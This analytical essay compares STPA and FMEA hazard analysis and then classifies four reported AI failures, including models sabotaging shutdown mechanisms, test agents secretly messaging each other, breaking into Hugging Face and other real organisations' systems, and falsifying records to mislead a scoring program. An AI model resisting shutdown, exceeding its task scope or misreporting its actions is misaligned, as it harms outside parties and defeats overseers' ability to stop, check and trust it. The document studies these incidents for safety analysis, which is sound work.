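A panel debated the question the following year, and the transcript is the NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022). Matt Gibson of EPRI argued that modern hazard analysis can provide high assurance if it is part of a wider engineering process, and that the analysis may show where a plant needs diversity. Shem Malmquist, an airline pilot and expert on accident investigation, pointed out that diversity has gaps too, because two different systems that follow the same wrong requirement will both do the wrong thing. He gave the Boeing MAX as an example.

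At the junction, the fixed timetable is a form of diversity because it protects pedestrians even from flaws in the AI that nobody listed. But if the city underestimates how long an elderly person needs to cross, and uses that figure for both the timetable and the AI's training, neither will protect that person. STPA gives the analyst a chance to notice the error because the analysis includes the city authority as a controller.

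Although nobody can prove completeness, two separate analyses can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one analysis finds *n₁* hazards, another finds *n₂*, and *m* are common to both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

For the braking system, STPA found 22 distinct hazards and FMEA found 19, with 11 common to both. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards. Together the two analyses found 30, so both may have missed about eight.

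Sulaman and colleagues did not make this calculation, and its result is approximate. It assumes that each method is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the other finds it. The true total is higher than 38 if some hazards are easy to find with either method, and lower if each method is good at finding what the other misses. Still, an estimate of eight missing hazards is a better guide to the need for a backup than an assurance that the analysis was thorough.

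### Time and training

The evidence on how long STPA takes is mixed. The students in Stuttgart needed about a quarter more time for STPA than for FMEA, while Sulaman and colleagues estimated roughly equal times for the two methods, without measuring them precisely. According to slides on subsea systems from NTNU, a Norwegian university, an analysis of American missile defence took two people three months. That is little work for a system so large and important, but it would be a lot for a single road junction.

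Leveson disagrees with Hoem and colleagues about when STPA is worth the effort. Leveson considers it an advantage that engineers can start STPA while a system is still a concept, when changes are cheap. Hoem and colleagues write that the time and knowledge STPA requires limit its value early in the design of a control centre's screens and alarms. Both may be right, because they have different tasks in mind. A rough control structure takes little time to draw and can reveal that an operator has no way to stop the AI. Working out every scenario for a screen that the designers will soon replace is probably a waste of effort.

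Learning STPA takes more time than analyzing a small system with it. Thomas contrasts the regulator's introductory sessions with a full 80-hour course, and recommends that teams also have an experienced facilitator. He writes that people who have long used the older methods often have the most trouble learning STPA, though some of the best performers at the regulator were specialists in calculating probabilities.

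An analysis also creates work for the people who carry out its recommendations. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that most of the remedies proposed in the radiotherapy studies added to the staff's workload, whatever the method. Of the studies, 62% recommended changes to procedures and 54% recommended more checks, while very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of an error. If a hospital adds a checklist for every scenario, its staff may eventually be too busy to follow any of them. STPA does not prevent this, but analysts can treat the extra work as a change to the control structure and look for the hazards it brings.

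### Different analysts, different results

In the radiotherapy review, two teams used STPA to analyse the same treatment machine, the Halcyon:

| Analysis | Unsafe control actions | Causal scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2019 | 144 | 385 |
| Published in 2022 | 110 | 254 |

One team listed 50% more scenarios than the other. We can't tell from the counts alone whether that team found more dangers, drew a wider boundary around the system, or divided the same dangers more finely. To find out, someone would have to match the two lists entry by entry, as Sulaman and colleagues did for the brakes.

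Analysts who use FMEA also seem to disagree with each other. Another study in the review applied FMEA to radiosurgery at three hospitals and found between 104 and 146 failure modes at each. Some of that variation is legitimate, because the hospitals work in different ways.

Thomas reports that a small team can achieve consistent results if its members have different backgrounds and ways of thinking. The regulator's staff were more cautious in their own section of the same report, writing that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the analysts and that the regulator had no criteria for judging that competence. Both statements can be true, but the staff's concern matters more to a regulator who receives an analysis from people it doesn't know.

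For an important system, it is best to have two teams work separately and then compare their lists. This costs nearly twice as much, but engineers get the hazards from both lists and can estimate how many both teams missed. They can also see why the lists differ. For example, if only one team assumed that the operator would notice a frozen picture, that assumption needs testing.

### Language models as analysts

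A language model can considerably reduce the work of STPA, because much of it consists of going through combinations of commands and contexts and writing up the results in a standard form. Hong et al. and Carlucci et al. each used one, and then had to merge its long lists into much shorter ones.

These results show that a model can produce long lists of hazards, so the length of a list is an even worse measure of quality than it was before. A person has to spend time on each hazard, but a model can list a thousand in minutes, and a reviewer who has to read them all may miss an important one. It is more useful to count how many entries experts accept as real and distinct, and how many hazards the experts found that the model did not list.

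Blind tests are also harder to arrange for a model than for a human analyst. An analyst who has never heard of an accident can't be influenced by it, but a model's training data may include the investigators' report. If the model identifies the cause of the Mars Polar Lander's crash, it may just be repeating that report. Researchers can avoid this by using accidents that became public after the model's training data ended and by blocking internet searches during the test. Recent incidents involving AI agents would work, as long as the researchers describe each system as it was designed and leave out anything learned from the incident.

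Two runs of the same model will tend to miss the same things, so their lists will overlap more than those of two separate teams, and the fish-counting formula will give a total that is too low. A model's list is more informative when the engineers have already written their own without seeing it. They can then use the model's list to look for contexts they forgot, such as a cyclist on the crossing, and check each suggestion against the design.

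## How well do the two classes sort real AI failures?

MILTON and the junction AI are imaginary, so their inventors decided their motives. In real failures, investigators have to infer the motive. In four cases from 2023 to 2026, it was fairly easy to establish what had been harmed and much harder to establish what the AI was trying to achieve. In three of them, the two answers at least partly conflict, because the AI caused harm outside its stated objectives mainly by pursuing a task that people had given it.

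### A robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

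Cruise intended the manoeuvre as a safety measure to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which found no failure of hardware or software. The problem was the car's process model. The car had lost track of the woman just before the impact and recorded the collision as a blow to the side. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

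This case is easy to sort because the harm was to safety, which people had asked the car to protect, and the command served a purpose that the designers had given the car. The car's design and logs explain the manoeuvre without any need to assume a hidden aim. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this design because it had faced heavy criticism when its taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. If that is why the car cleared the lane so quickly, it was carrying out a trade-off between traffic and safety that people had made.

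An ordinary STPA would probably have listed the command. Pulling over is usually sensible, so the analyst has to look for the exceptions:

- The driving system / provides / pull over / while a person is under the car / (the car moves while touching a person).

The analyst doesn't have to imagine how the person got there, which helps because Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The analyst would only have needed to ask what the car should do after hitting something it could not identify.

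Staying put can also be hazardous, because a stationary taxi may block an ambulance. The analyst would then face a conflict like the one at the junction and would have to change the control structure. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Nobody seems to have published an STPA of the car, so whether a real team would have thought of this context is a matter of judgment.

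The aftermath is harder to sort than the crash. Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging to several of the officials and reporters it briefed. California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash, the chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman argues that this lack of openness, not the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. In the MILTON study's categories, the event would receive codes for safety, compliance and public relations, so it would fall into both classes, even though the compliance and public relations failures had nothing to do with the AI's aims.

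### Models that avoided being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down and carried on working. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the researchers explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

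Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. Its researchers built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
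| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down after you have handed in your answers | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. The figures within the table can be compared with each other, though. If the model had been protecting itself, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more. When it failed to comply in the 84% version, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The clearest instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, from resisting in 500 runs each.

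The researchers class the behaviour as an accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to unintended harm, rather than as evidence that a model was pursuing its own agenda. They acknowledge that their instructions may not work elsewhere and that a mild preference for survival remains possible. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about three in 1,000. The models' output also often raised the possibility that the situation was a puzzle. In the 84% version, 89% of Gemini's failures included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The researchers did not test Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to persuade.

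In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that unclear instructions and instrumental goals are compatible explanations. The commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is doing what Omohundro's chess robot does, and that a clear instruction only temporarily outweighs that reasoning. A reply distinguished this narrow reason, which depends on the task, from a general tendency to survive that a model might acquire in training. The experiment is evidence only of the narrow reason. In the formula for the junction AI, a clearer instruction increases the penalty for ignoring the command but does not change the gain from ignoring it.

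For sorting purposes, both sides describe much the same behaviour. The model protected a task that people had given it, and in doing so weakened their ability to stop it. It completed the maths, so no stated objective was harmed. The case therefore belongs in the same class as the junction AI that ignores "suspend" to keep the traffic moving.

As with that command, STPA covers this failure mainly in Step 4. An analyst could also list "provides changes to its own shutdown mechanism" as an unsafe control action for the AI, but only if the control structure showed that the AI, and not just people, had access to that mechanism.

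Later experiments found a wider range of motives. Of the runs in *SurvAIval* (2026) in which agents acted to preserve themselves, 37% included a reference to the agent's own fate, 30% to the task and 19% to other people. Different changes to the test affected the first two reasons. Lowering the stakes cut the cases citing the agent's own fate from 10% to 3% of all runs but left those citing the task at 12%. Giving the agent less autonomy roughly halved the cases citing the task but left those citing its own fate unchanged.

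In *SurvAIval*, one agent was asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It acted to preserve itself in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another test, agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). Someone who saw only the refusal to delete the memory might well call it self-preservation.

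Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human behaviour, avoiding harm to others or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". As *Model Incrimination* argues, concerning behaviour alone does not establish misalignment, because it can also come from confusion. The more convincing experiments change one thing, such as the wording or the stakes, and check whether the behaviour changes.

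### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by having each agent break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, gaining access to private databases and code.

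The best account of their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote in their reasoning. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis recorded every apparent reason:

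| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

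The counts add up to 367, so agents had between three and four reasons on average. For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scoring.

The agents focused so much on the scoring because many of them had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. The agents soon worked out the flags by other means, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked a company largely to get around this check. OpenAI had not included the check, so in STPA's terms, the agents' process model was wrong.

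Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. At least one refused to take part. METR found no agent that alerted a human and only three to six that considered it.

Self-preservation explains very little here. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their score or end their run, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large budget left concluded that its sacrifice was "rational". MILTON's designers had a category for an AI that protects itself, but no obvious category for one that sacrifices itself for other AIs. Nobody had told these agents to help one another in the test. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behavior, but the investigators did not examine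 the training.

The agents also falsified parts of at least 96 of the records. As far as METR could tell, they did this to mislead the scoring program, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. However, they gave Hugging Face innocuous descriptions of malicious material.

These findings rest mainly on what the agents wrote. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol sort most of it, and they did not check the table of reasons in detail. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable. Because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, the investigators could not rerun it with changed instructions and had no equivalent of Google DeepMind's experiment.

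The harm fits both classes. Hugging Face lost control of private data, which had nothing to do with the objectives of the test, but the agents were also undermining the valid measurement of hacking ability that OpenAI wanted. The agents' aim is just as hard to classify. Most of them were pursuing the programmed goal if it was a passing score, but had abandoned it if it was an honest attempt using the specified flaw, as the instructions said. Under either reading, the task had not given them the goal of helping other agents.

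An STPA with the right boundary would have listed "the agent attacks a computer outside the test" as an unsafe command, because it is an obvious one to forbid in a test of hacking. The boundary matters because an analysis limited to the company's own losses, like the STPA of coding agents, would count the damage to Hugging Face only indirectly. The messages between agents are a more serious gap, because a diagram of the intended design would have shown each agent working alone and so left the messages out.

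A second unsafe command came from people. Agents had been leaving one another messages on a shared internal service since at least 26 June. On 4 July they overloaded it. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed a weakness that had given agents too much access, and wiped the service. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day. An analyst could write:

- OpenAI / provides / permission to restart the tests / while the agents can still communicate / (agents act together without supervision).

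An analyst could write this entry without a theory of the agents' goals. It concerns whether to restart a system after a fault, which is a familiar kind of decision, and an ordinary STPA of the testing process would have had a good chance of including it.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. As at OpenAI, the models were taking part in hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In its first account, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation and so seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise.

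In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its view of the motive. It now attributed the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything.

The detailed assessment covers three of the incidents, and the models differed:

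| Model | What it did | What it made of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target |
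| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to outsiders | Decided that it was using a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

The explanations from July and September correspond to two causes in STPA. A model that mistakes the internet for a simulation has a wrong process model, which better information should correct, while one that would attack even if it knew the internet was real has a flawed control algorithm. The same question of which cause was at fault arose with the trained network that gave a green light while someone was crossing.

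Anthropic tested this by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the information was adequate, and involvement in the task seems to have distorted how the model interpreted it. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

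The research model decided to stop, but in most of the reruns it continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic found no concealment, but Mythos 5's account of events could still have misled a supervisor. One type of monitoring program reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The AI supplied part of the feedback about itself, so it could have defeated this check without trying to. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack.

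Anthropic was assessing its own models, so its findings call for some caution, although its second account was harsher than the first and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic could not identify a single cause in the training. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

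The harm fell on outside organisations, and the evidence suggests that the models were pursuing an assigned task. An analyst using STPA could have listed the unsafe commands without a special theory of AI. They include "the model attacks a system outside the exercise" and "the testers start the exercise while the environment is connected to the internet". Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. A third entry would concern the instructions, because none of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

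### Sorting the four cases

| Case | What suffered | Most likely aim | Class by harm | Class by motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi | The pedestrian's safety | Reaching a safe stopping place | Programmed goals | Programmed goals |
| Shutdown experiments, 2025 | The operator's ability to stop the model | Finishing the maths problems | Outside | Programmed goals |
| Hugging Face | An outside company's systems and data; the validity of the test | Passing the test; for some agents, helping others | Mainly outside | Mixed |
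| Anthropic's tests | Outside organisations' systems and data | Completing the exercise | Outside | Programmed goals |

The two ways of sorting agree fully only on the Cruise crash. They contradict each other on the shutdown experiments and the Anthropic incidents. An analyst who took "risks outside the programmed goals" to mean an AI with its own agenda would misunderstand both. The classification of the Hugging Face case depends on whether "programmed goal" means the score or an honest attempt at the task, and the agents that helped others don't fit neatly under either meaning.

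None of the four is a clear case of an AI causing harm mainly to pursue a goal nobody gave it. This doesn't show that such cases are rare, because four well-documented events are not a representative sample, and some of the agents in *SurvAIval* did cite their own fate.

The entries for harm are also more certain than those for motive. Anthropic revised its explanation of the same break-ins within six weeks, while the list of harms to three of the organisations stayed much the same. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation for their behaviour. A table like this one therefore needs "unknown" as a possible motive and a note of the evidence for each entry. An experiment that changes the instructions should carry more weight as evidence of motive than a sentence in a model's reasoning.

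Sorting these events afterwards does not show that anyone would have predicted them. It is easy to write "pull over while a person is under the car" once investigators have reported exactly that. CAST, a method related to STPA, is meant for analyzing past accidents, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* mentions its use on the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima disaster, but explaining an accident well does not show that the method could have predicted it. Sorting events into the two classes is even less of a test, because every harm either affects a programmed goal or doesn't, so no event could prove the division wrong.

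Anthropic already knew of milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but its pre-release tests did not reveal the risk of these incidents. No test combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test.
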